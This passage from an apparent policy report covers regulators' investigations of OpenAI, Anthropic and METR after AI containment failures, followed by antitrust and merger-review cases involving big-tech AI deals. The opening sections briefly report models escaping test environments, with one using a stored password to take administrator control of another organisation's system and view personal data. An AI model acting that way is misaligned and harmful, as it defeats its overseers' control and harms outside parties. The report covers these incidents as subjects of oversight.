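The FTC's current investigation began in the summer of 2026, before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue (Capelouto and Gold, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026), so the rogue AI incidents cannot have been the original reason for it, though they have since become a main subject. The FTC confirmed the investigation on 30 September, after the New York Post reported on it and a day after industry leaders signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called it the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents.

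The FTC then issued civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long, over twice the length of the 2023 demand, according to Curi's unnamed source. The agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Officials could use these to compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew, which is the basis of a deception case. The agency has confirmed the subpoenas and their connection to possible consumer-protection violations but would not comment further, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

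Anthropic soon confirmed part of the source's account. It disclosed in its IPO filing that the FTC had asked for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security, as Almazora reported in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026). The request for product safety material is important because the FTC could have asked only about advertising and personal data.

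The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Testimony can fill gaps that documents leave. Lawyers can spend weeks on a written answer, but an executive under oath has to respond to follow-up questions about who knew of a warning and what they did about it.

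Capelouto and Gold described METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models for dangerous abilities, as a subject of the FTC's investigation alongside the developers. According to Curi, the agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later. Whatever the FTC's reasons, an evaluator could have useful evidence, such as its test results and its correspondence with a developer about what the evaluator was allowed to see. Officials could then check the developer's account against records that the developer had not selected.

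The FTC sent its first known demands for documents about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. That is quick for a federal agency, but logs can disappear and memories can fade in three months. By late October, the FTC had confirmed sending demands to only two developers and had announced no findings. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, so the company treats a binding outcome as possible.

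### The dispute over California's subpoenas

In June, a coalition of state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion, state attorneys general (2026) wrote to tell the company that it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws and to ask it to preserve all relevant documents and data. Such a letter does not produce any evidence, but a company that destroys records after receiving one faces serious consequences if the matter reaches court.

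Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed OpenAI under section 8-19-9 of the state code, part of Alabama's law on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The state demanded all documents on the Hugging Face attack, details of the tests that led to it and of the safety measures used in training, and information on every employee who had helped train the model. It also demanded the names of people who had raised concerns beforehand, according to Gizmodo (2026). OpenAI had until 14 September to comply.

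The request for names could lead investigators to the best witnesses. It could also make employees more reluctant to put a warning in writing if they expect the state to learn their names.

The state's lawyers defined the incident using two web pages, OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August and Hugging Face's technical report as it stood on 19 August. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* (2026) notes that lawyers specify the date of the version they mean as a precaution when they expect a page to change. The state's definition of OpenAI included its non-profit foundation and board members.

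California served its own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state wanted more detail on the security of the company's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued about seven weeks later.

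In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected security incidents in general terms. According to the state, OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

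OpenAI has presented itself as cooperative. In June a spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that the company took the concerns of the attorneys general seriously and would "engage constructively with their offices". After Alabama's subpoena, its spokesperson Nate Evans said that OpenAI was conducting "a thorough review along with external advisors" and would share a technical report when it was done. Both statements came before California's lawsuit and do not address the accusation that OpenAI withheld records. A technical report would help outsiders understand the attack, but it would leave OpenAI to decide what to disclose, a decision that a subpoena is meant to give the state.

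California's description comes from one side of a lawsuit, so it warrants some caution. Companies commonly hand over documents in stages while they negotiate the scope of a subpoena, and seven weeks is early in that process. OpenAI might have good reason to black out details of unrepaired security holes. Communications with lawyers are also privileged, so a company that has its lawyers run an internal inquiry may be able to withhold much of it.

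Even by the state's account, the subpoenas produced some information. In its dealings with the Attorney General's Office, OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, which gives investigators much more to ask about. But the count does not show how the agents got out, what harm they did, or whether staff had repeatedly missed the same warning. To find out, California needs the logs and internal messages it says it did not receive.

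The lawsuit gives the state another way to get them. Once a case is under way, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that withholds evidence. This process, known as discovery, is usually more thorough than an exchange of letters with an investigator, but it is slower, and OpenAI can first ask the judge to dismiss the case.

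### Who gets to see the evidence

Even if the FTC receives all the records it has asked for, safety researchers may never see them. The agency can hire outside experts, but they would also have to keep the material secret. European officials may generally use evidence only for the purpose they collected it for, and British officials can be prosecuted for disclosing evidence unlawfully. Confidentiality makes it easier for companies to hand over sensitive records, and publishing details of a model's hacking methods could help attackers. But confidentiality also stops other developers and independent researchers from learning how a containment failure happened.

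Such evidence is most likely to become public through a lawsuit. California's complaint revealed the incident count that OpenAI had given the state privately. A settlement usually reveals less, because the authority publishes a short statement of the violations and keeps the rest of its file private.

In Anthropic's case, the public learned more from disclosure under securities law than from the FTC. A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic's filing of 26 October described four models that had broken out of their test environments, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system, gathered more credentials and viewed one person's personal data. These look like the four cases that Anthropic had published by September, since the number and the main cause are the same,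 although Almazora calls them previously undisclosed. The filing therefore seems to have added detail about known cases rather than new ones.

Anthropic also told investors that it had suspended some cybersecurity evaluations before release, paused its riskier training environments, and delayed training its next base model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft. A developer that remains privately owned does not have to publish such a filing.

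Timing limits what an authority can do with the evidence it gets. Between the FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI and the one in October 2026, the company went from GPT-4 to GPT-6.1 Astra. The cloud study took a year to produce a report, and by then the companies had replaced the models that were on sale when it began. Authorities can use subpoenas to establish what a developer knew before an accident and to support a penalty afterwards. Officials would need continuous access to the tests to judge a model before its release, and neither a 6(b) order nor a civil investigative demand provides that.

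## Whether merger review reaches deals between AI developers and large technology companies

Authorities can use merger review to block a deal or attach conditions to it, whereas they mostly learn from subpoenas what a developer has already done. Large technology companies have put tens of billions of dollars into AI developers since 2019, but they have rarely bought a leading developer outright, and authorities have spent much of their effort working out whether the deals were mergers.

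### Why the deals are hard to classify

A cloud company that finances an AI developer usually takes a minority stake and signs several contracts with the developer, whereas the buyer in an ordinary takeover acquires most of the shares and then runs the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes the largest of these arrangements. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion but had no right to appoint a director. It held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, the two companies shared revenue, and for years Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. Such contracts might together let an investor steer the developer, even if each could be ordinary business on its own.

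The form of payment also complicates merger review. An investor may pay partly in cloud credits, which the developer can spend only in the investor's data centres. It may also lend through convertible notes, which are loans that can later turn into shares. The investor then owns no shares at first, even though the developer may already depend on it.

Some large companies hire a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, including two of its founders. It also paid Inflection for a licence to its technology and a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection kept its name, products and intellectual property. Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people in a free labour market and had not bought a business.

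### What makes a deal a merger

Before an authority can consider harm to competition, it usually has to decide whether the investor has gained enough control and whether the deal is large enough or has enough connection with the country.

British law recognises three levels of control. A company with a controlling interest usually has most of the votes. One with de facto control can determine another company's policy (its strategy and behaviour in the market) without a majority. Material influence, the lowest level, is the ability to affect that policy, for instance through a large minority stake, a board seat or the other company's dependence on a loan. If an investor moves to a higher level, that counts as a new merger, so an authority can examine an old partnership again.

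EU law requires the ability to exercise lasting decisive influence, which is harder to establish than material influence. Fortune (2024) reported in May that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI would not face a formal EU investigation because it fell short of a takeover.

Under the British rules in force until the end of 2024, a deal could meet the size requirement in either of two ways. Under the turnover test, the target company needed more than £70 million in yearly UK sales. Under the share-of-supply test, the two companies together had to supply or buy at least 25% of some type of goods or services in the UK, and the deal had to increase that share. The CMA could choose the type of goods or services fairly freely. It also had to act within four months of the deal's completion or of the important facts becoming known, whichever came later.

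### The test applied to Amazon and Anthropic

The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) applies these tests to a $4 billion investment. Amazon provided $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, in notes convertible into non-voting shares. Its cloud division became Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to offer future models through Amazon's platform. Amazon also gained the right to be consulted on significant business issues and raise concerns about them.

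Amazon maintained that it had no material influence over the developer. The CMA said that contracts like these could contribute to such influence, particularly if they made a developer dependent on its cloud supplier. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, because the deal failed both size tests.

Anthropic's UK sales in its last financial year did not exceed the £70 million threshold. The test counts only the target's sales, so Amazon's worldwide sales of $575 billion made no difference. The CMA then tried several descriptions of what both companies supplied, and several ways of measuring their shares, but none gave a combined share of 25%. CCIA (2024), from an industry association, had predicted this result, pointing out that the companies seemed to overlap only in developing foundation models, where the CMA had itself identified more than 300 competitors.

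The CMA ended its inquiry in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon could influence Anthropic or whether the partnership harmed competition. Amazon's investment was one of the largest in a frontier developer, but it fell outside merger review because Anthropic's British business was still too small.

### The other British decisions

Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral was much smaller. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft put €15 million into bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. Mistral promised to use some of Microsoft's computing power and to distribute its main models through Microsoft's cloud. But Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere and could sell through other platforms, and the contracts did not require Microsoft's consent for its commercial decisions. The CMA found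 that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral.

The CMA's reasoning had wider effects than its decision, because it said that dependence on a cloud supplier could amount to influence even without a significant shareholding. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called this test so vague and broad that it cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer. However, companies could easily design contracts to avoid a precise rule, and the test is meant to catch influence that a share register does not reveal.

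The CMA had more success in establishing that it could review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejected the argument that Microsoft had only recruited staff. British law lets the CMA review the acquisition of an "enterprise", which can be part of a business's activities and need not be a legal entity. Foundation models quickly become outdated, so the CMA regarded the team that develops them as the core of the business. The people and their shared know-how alone would have been enough to count as an enterprise, and the licence strengthened the case.

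Inflection failed the turnover test, so the CMA instead tested the companies' combined share of UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70%. Nearly all of those visits were to ChatGPT, which the CMA attributed to Microsoft because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had 5% or less, so the deal would have failed this test too if the CMA had treated OpenAI as independent.

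The CMA found that it had jurisdiction but cleared the deal without conditions. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots with website data, and its position was not improving. Inflection promoted Pi's emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see this as much of a threat, and Microsoft's internal documents rarely mentioned Inflection.

Alphabet's partnership with Anthropic resembled Amazon's. Google held non-voting shares and convertible debt, supplied computing power, distributed Claude and could advise on important business decisions. In November 2024 the CMA decided the deal did not qualify for review. One of its two main reasons was that Google lacked material influence over Anthropic, according to TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks*.

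The case also exposed a weakness in voluntary notification, which is that an authority may not know about contracts it needs to see to judge an investor's influence. Some of Google's rights were in a side letter whose first version dated from October 2022. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* says the CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, during the Amazon inquiry.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

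The longest British inquiry began after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to join him, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive within days. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control of it, and opened an investigation on 8 December.

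The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took 15 months. Microsoft admitted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft used its leverage. The CMA found that Microsoft could put considerable pressure on OpenAI through its money, computing power and rights over OpenAI's technology. But OpenAI had also raised money elsewhere and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. In January 2025, during the inquiry, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing power. In March, the CMA concluded that Microsoft did not determine OpenAI's commercial policy and that no new merger had occurred.

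The CMA could no longer review the influence that Microsoft gained over OpenAI in 2019, because the deadline had passed. CMA staff had seen no reason to investigate at the time, since OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. An authority therefore has to recognise an important AI partnership while the developer is small, when the deal is least likely to meet the size thresholds for review. The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

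### Germany, the European Commission and the *Illumina* judgment

Under a test intended for young companies with few sales, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in the country. Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024) explains that the price of the Inflection deal was above that threshold. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the Bundeskartellamt agreed with the CMA that hiring a whole team could fall under merger law. But Pi had too few German users for Inflection's operations there to count as substantial, so the authority could not review the deal.

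The Bundeskartellamt had already found that Microsoft did not have to notify its involvement in OpenAI for merger review, though the agency would look again if Microsoft's influence grew. It added that as long as the two companies counted as separate, their cooperation had to comply with other competition law. A partnership that falls outside merger review can therefore still break the rules on agreements between companies.

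The European Commission's main merger threshold covers deals in which the companies have more than €5 billion in combined worldwide turnover and at least two of them each have more than €250 million in the EU. Inflection's EU turnover was far below €250 million. However, Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets national authorities refer smaller deals to the Commission, and seven countries had asked it to examine the Inflection deal.

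On 3 September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country with its own merger rules cannot refer a deal to the European Commission if those rules do not cover it. The case concerned Illumina, a gene-sequencing company that had bought Grail, a developer of cancer tests with no European sales. The Commission had encouraged national authorities to refer the deal even though they had no power to review it themselves, and had then prohibited it.

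Two weeks later the seven countries had withdrawn their requests, as The Hindu's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* reported, and the Commission dropped the case. The Commission still said that the agreements with Inflection amounted to a merger under EU law. Both it and the Bundeskartellamt accepted that hiring a team and licensing its technology could be a merger, but neither could review this deal.

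National law can partly fill the gap, because Italy, Denmark and several other countries allow their authorities to call in deals below the usual thresholds for review. In late 2024 Italy used this power to refer the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software manages the chips that run AI models, to the Commission. The Commission cleared the purchase without conditions that December, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

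### The United States and the deals of 2025 and 2026

In 2026, US law requires companies to notify the federal antitrust agencies of most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million. The requirement covers voting shares and assets, but generally not non-voting shares, convertible notes before they convert, non-exclusive licences or the hiring of staff. The agencies can still sue over a deal that companies did not have to report, but by then the engineers may have moved and the companies may have exchanged technology.

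News organisations reported in 2024 that the FTC was looking into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and a similar one between Amazon and the start-up Adept. In 2025 they reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's arrangement with Character.AI, which also combined hiring with a licence. None of these inquiries is known to have led to a challenge. The FTC also published a study of cloud partnerships in January 2025, but it was not a merger review and could not block a deal.

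Companies later used the same structures for much larger sums. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive. Meta took non-voting shares, so the deal did not trigger the usual notification, even though Scale also supplied Meta's rivals. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to a non-exclusive licence with Groq, a designer of AI chips, for a reported $20 billion and hired its founder and other senior staff. The following month FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

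Elon Musk's companies used ordinary acquisitions. SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. Musk already led both companies, so the deal removed little or no competition between them. SpaceX later bought Cursor, a coding tool that gave programmers access to models from several developers. That purchase raises a more familiar concern, because the owner of one model now controls a tool through which its rivals reach programmers. Neither US agency is known to have challenged either deal in court.

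| Deal | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft/OpenAI | Bundeskartellamt | No duty to notify |
| Microsoft/OpenAI | CMA | March 2025: no new merger |
| Microsoft/Mistral | CMA | May 2024: no material influence |
| Microsoft/Inflection | CMA | September 2024: a merger; cleared without conditions |
| Microsoft/Inflection | European Commission | September 2024: dropped after countries withdrew their requests |
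| Microsoft/Inflection | Bundeskartellamt | November 2024: too little business in Germany |
| Amazon/Anthropic | CMA | September 2024: too small for review |
| Alphabet/Anthropic | CMA | November 2024: did not qualify for review |
| Nvidia/Run:ai | European Commission | December 2024: cleared without conditions |
| Meta/Scale AI, Nvidia/Groq, SpaceX/xAI, SpaceX/Cursor | FTC and Justice Department | No known court challenge |

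No authority in the table blocked a deal or imposed a condition. Only the CMA's Inflection inquiry and the Commission's Run:ai review got as far as assessing harm to competition.

### Whether the thresholds have changed

In January 2025, Britain changed the tests that determine which deals the CMA can review. Parliament raised the turnover threshold to £100 million, which spares some smaller deals, and added a test aimed at powerful buyers. Under the new test, the CMA can review a deal if one company has at least 33% of the supply of some product in the UK and more than £350 million in UK sales, and the other has a British connection. The two companies no longer need to sell the same thing.

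Under this test, the CMA's review of Amazon's investment in Anthropic might have gone further. Amazon easily exceeds the sales threshold and probably supplies a third of some product or service in Britain, and Anthropic was already selling Claude there. The CMA would then have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic has also grown so much since 2024 that a new investment would probably meet the turnover test.

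Other changes may lead to less intervention. The CMA said in 2025 that it would more often leave worldwide deals to foreign authorities if their action was likely to protect British customers. The government has proposed making the tests for material influence and share of supply more predictable, which could reduce the flexibility the CMA used against Microsoft in the Inflection case.

Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's Bundeskartellamt, proposed lowering the €400 million deal-value threshold to €300 million and counting a target's likely future business in the country, according to Noerr's *Aqui hire the Microsoft Inflection case and its implications*. The second change would matter more for AI. Inflection's deal was already above the value threshold and fell outside review only because the company had too few German users at the time. The European Commission began revising its merger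 guidelines in 2025, but guidelines explain how it assesses harm and cannot give it power over deals outside the Merger Regulation.

### Whether safety could count

An authority that wanted to consider safety in a merger case would have to connect it with harm to competition. The most promising connection is quality. The CMA noted in the Inflection case that a merged company might raise prices or let quality and innovation decline. It listed safety among the measures for judging a foundation model, and competitors named it alongside accuracy, price and speed. Suppose two developers compete for hospitals by offering well-tested models. If they merged, the combined company would have less reason to keep paying for the tests, and an authority could object on that ground.

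When Microsoft bought LinkedIn in 2016, the European Commission treated privacy as something companies could compete on, which is a precedent for treating safety the same way. But the CMA did not assess whether the loss of Inflection would make chatbots less safe. Its analysis of quality dealt mainly with Pi's abilities and emotional intelligence.

This approach would cover only the safety that customers care about, and they have little reason to pay for containing unreleased models. Merger law also treats faster innovation as a benefit, so an authority could not block an investment on the ground that it would help a developer build dangerous models sooner. A merger between two leading developers might slow the race that worries Amodei, but it would be among the deals authorities are most likely to oppose.

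The CMA came closest to a safety question in its OpenAI inquiry. OpenAI's non-profit board, which existed partly to put the company's mission ahead of profit, had used its strongest power by dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, though employees and executives had also played an important part. It examined these events only as evidence of who controlled OpenAI's commercial policy, and its remit did not cover whether a large investor had weakened a check on the developer's behaviour. Safety work comes up in the decision only where OpenAI insists that it alone decides how to divide resources between research, safety and products.

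Some governments can intervene in mergers for reasons other than competition. British ministers can do so to protect media plurality, financial stability or the response to a public health emergency. AI safety is not one of the current grounds, though Parliament can approve new ones. A separate law lets ministers block or attach conditions to deals that threaten national security, and it requires buyers to notify the government of many AI acquisitions. The US government can review foreign investments on security grounds. These security powers might stop a hostile state from buying a developer, but the US power does not apply when one American company invests in another.

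A competition authority also cannot clear a deal on condition that the developer improves its containment, because conditions have to remedy a loss of competition that the authority has found. In most of these cases, the authority never reached the stage of looking for such a loss.

Officials have used charity law to obtain safety conditions in a corporate deal. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. They secured commitments that the non-profit's safety committee could halt a model's release, and that directors would consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety. Neither state had to prove harm to competition. This method would not work with Google or Anthropic because it depends on OpenAI's charitable origins. California still sued OpenAI over its safety practices about a year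 later.

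## What cases about market power have required of AI companies

An authority can act without a merger to review if a company misuses its existing market power. In 2026 the European Commission and Brazil's competition authority ordered Meta to let rival chatbots back onto WhatsApp, and Britain's CMA ordered Google to let publishers keep their articles out of its AI products. None of these orders concerns how dangerous a model is, but a company may defend a restriction by arguing that lifting it would be unsafe, and officials then have to decide whether that is true.

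### How an authority builds a case

Officials first define the market by working out which products customers would accept as substitutes. The usual test is whether a lasting price rise of 5–10% would lose the seller so many customers that it would be unprofitable. Because most messaging apps and many chatbots are free, officials also look at what the products do and how people use them. In the WhatsApp case, the market is consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

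The authority then has to show that the company dominates this market. Market share matters, and so does how hard it is for users to leave. A WhatsApp user who prefers another app has to persuade friends to move too. The Commission provisionally found that Meta had been dominant since at least January 2023. Meta's power is in messaging, but the Commission is worried about harm in AI assistants, where Meta is one competitor among several.

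Dominance is lawful, so the authority must also prove abuse. European courts traditionally treated a refusal of access as abuse only if rivals could not compete without the facility and the refusal threatened all effective competition. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this rule in a case about Google's refusal to allow an electric-car charging app on Android Auto, its software for car dashboards. The court held that if the owner built a platform for other companies to use, refusing access can be unlawful even if rivals could survive without it.

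A post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blogs, *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, argues that this ruling covers WhatsApp's business service, which Meta built for outside companies. The Commission seems to agree, since it describes the service as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". But according to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, the Commission will still have to prove that access is indispensable, not just attractive.

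The company can try to justify its conduct, for instance on technical or security grounds, but must supply the evidence. If the justification fails, the authority can order the company to stop and take steps to restore competition.

A refusal of access is harder to challenge in the United States. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that even a monopolist generally has no duty to help its rivals, so the case against Meta would probably be hard to win in an American court.

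### Rules that need no proof of abuse

Dominance cases can take many years. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Britain's digital markets regime let officials regulate the largest platforms sooner, because neither requires proof of an abuse.

Under the DMA, a company normally becomes a "gatekeeper" if it has a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission does not have to define a market or prove dominance. The gatekeeper must follow a fixed list of rules, such as a ban on favouring its own products in search rankings. The Act covers search engines, operating systems, messaging apps and virtual assistants, but not AI models as such.

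Britain keeps a version of the dominance test. The CMA can give a company "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance there. Only companies with turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide qualify, and the status does not imply wrongdoing, as the CMA explained when it consulted on rules for Google. The CMA can then write proportionate rules, called conduct requirements, for that company alone.

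Brazil may adopt similar rules. *PL das big techs* (Magalhães, 2026) reported in early December that the country's lower house had approved a bill on the economic conduct of large technology companies.

### Access to WhatsApp and to chips

Until January 2026, people could use WhatsApp to talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, according to the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*. In October 2025 Meta announced terms that banned companies from offering AI assistants through WhatsApp's business service if the assistant was their main product there, while its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed on WhatsApp. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, recorded that the terms let Meta decide "in its sole discretion" which companies the ban covered.

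Italy acted first. It was already investigating Meta AI's place in WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms because they might do serious and irreparable harm to competition (the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025)).

In Brazil, Luzia and another start-up, Zapia, asked the competition authority, CADE, to intervene. CADE's investigators suspended the terms in January 2026. A federal court blocked their order on 22 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal District Court suspended Administrative Council for Economic Defense preventive measure*, but CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld it on 4 March.

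Meta then let rival chatbots back in for a fee. CADE's tribunal decided in April that the fee broke its order, because no such fee had applied before. CADE reported that the commissioner in charge compared the fee to a "constructive refusal to deal", meaning terms so costly that they work like a ban. Meta replied that the order did not prohibit charges and that its fee was commercially reasonable.

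The European Commission also considered the fee equivalent to a ban. Meta offered a month of free access in May (Morningstar, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*), but on 9 June the Commission ordered it to restore the old terms within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029. Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Italy had closed its own case a day earlier because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italian territory (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). The Commission has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law.

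Meta's rivals could expect the Commission to decide their complaint on evidence about a market, but a Chinese case against Nvidia about access to chips became part of bargaining between China and the United States. In 2020 China's market regulator let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, during trade talks with the United States, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law. That November, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

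### Defaults and bundling

Italy's original complaint was that Meta had pre-installed Meta AI in WhatsApp in March 2025, gaining users without having to compete for them. This is a tying theory, in which a company uses a product people depend on to push another one. The December order dealt with the ban on rivals and left Meta AI in the app.

In the leading American case, a federal judge, Amit Mehta, found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. Although the violation did not involve AI, Mehta's remedy of September 2025 also covers Google's Gemini chatbot, because Google could use the same kinds of contract to dominate the chatbot market. Google may not buy exclusive distribution for Gemini, or require phone makers to install it as a condition of getting Google's app store. It must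 also share some search data with qualifying competitors, which can include AI companies.

Google can still pay for default placement, and it kept its Chrome browser. Federal enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). States have asked the court to ban Google from paying to be the default on phones (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google has also appealed, and the two sides asked the court to hear the appeals as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

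Critics think the American courts have been timid. In September 2026 another judge declined to break up Google's advertising business. Vaheesan (2026) complained in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges had found violations but left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and filed briefs supporting the government.

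In January 2026 the CMA proposed a milder measure on defaults, which would make Google show people a choice of search services on Android phones and in Chrome. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* lists the three requirements the CMA had imposed on Google by mid-June, and this measure was not among them. It may not achieve much anyway. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that choice screens alone had failed to change market conditions in Europe.

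Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is investigating Microsoft's bundling, its default settings and how well its business software works with that of other companies. The investigation covers Windows, Office and the Copilot assistant, and a final decision is due in February 2027, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*. On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). The CMA would need to take a further step to impose any rule about Copilot.

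Australia's competition authority used consumer law against the same kind of bundling, so it did not have to prove that Microsoft was dominant. It sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at a higher price or cancel, and had not mentioned a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised the next month and offered refunds. The case concerns what Microsoft told customers about price and choice, not whether Copilot is safe.

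### Publishers' content

Google now answers many searches with an AI-written summary based partly on other people's websites. Publishers want readers to find them through Google, so it is hard for them to refuse this use of their work.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, obliges Google to let publishers withhold their search content from its generative AI. Publishers can withhold it from model training and fine-tuning, and from grounding, which means looking up content to support a particular answer. Google may not lower publishers' position in ordinary search results for opting out. It must also tell publishers how it uses their content, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately in AI-generated search results. Google has nine months to make all the changes.

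The requirement does not set a price, but the CMA expects publishers to bargain better once they can refuse. Two weeks later, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) added a rule that Google must rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features.

The European Commission is using ordinary competition law for a similar problem. SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and YouTube creators, or gives itself privileged access to their content at the expense of rival model developers. Google said the complaint "risks stifling innovation" in a highly competitive market, Fortune (2025) reported. The Commission does not appear to have announced any findings, so British publishers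 got a usable rule while the Commission was still investigating.

### How little of this concerned safety

None of these measures changed a developer's internal testing and containment, its incident reporting or its public claims about safety, and none limited the pace of development. Ribera's aim for the WhatsApp order is nearly the opposite of slowing development, since she wants it to help AI companies "innovate, scale up and reach their full potential".

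The CMA's rule on crediting sources comes closest to a product safeguard. It helps readers check the source of a doubtful medical answer from Google, but it does not prevent a model from giving dangerous instructions.

The CMA could perhaps go somewhat further. Its conduct requirements must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and must fit a closed list of permitted types. One permitted type is a duty to give users clear and accurate information, which might support a rule that a designated company disclose its assistant's known risks. A rule about an unreleased model would be much harder to justify, because the model has no users to inform.

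Authorities have pursued Meta, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia for their control of messaging, search, business software and chips. No authority appears to have accused OpenAI or Anthropic of abusing a dominant position, and OpenAI benefits from the WhatsApp order.

### When a company says that access is unsafe

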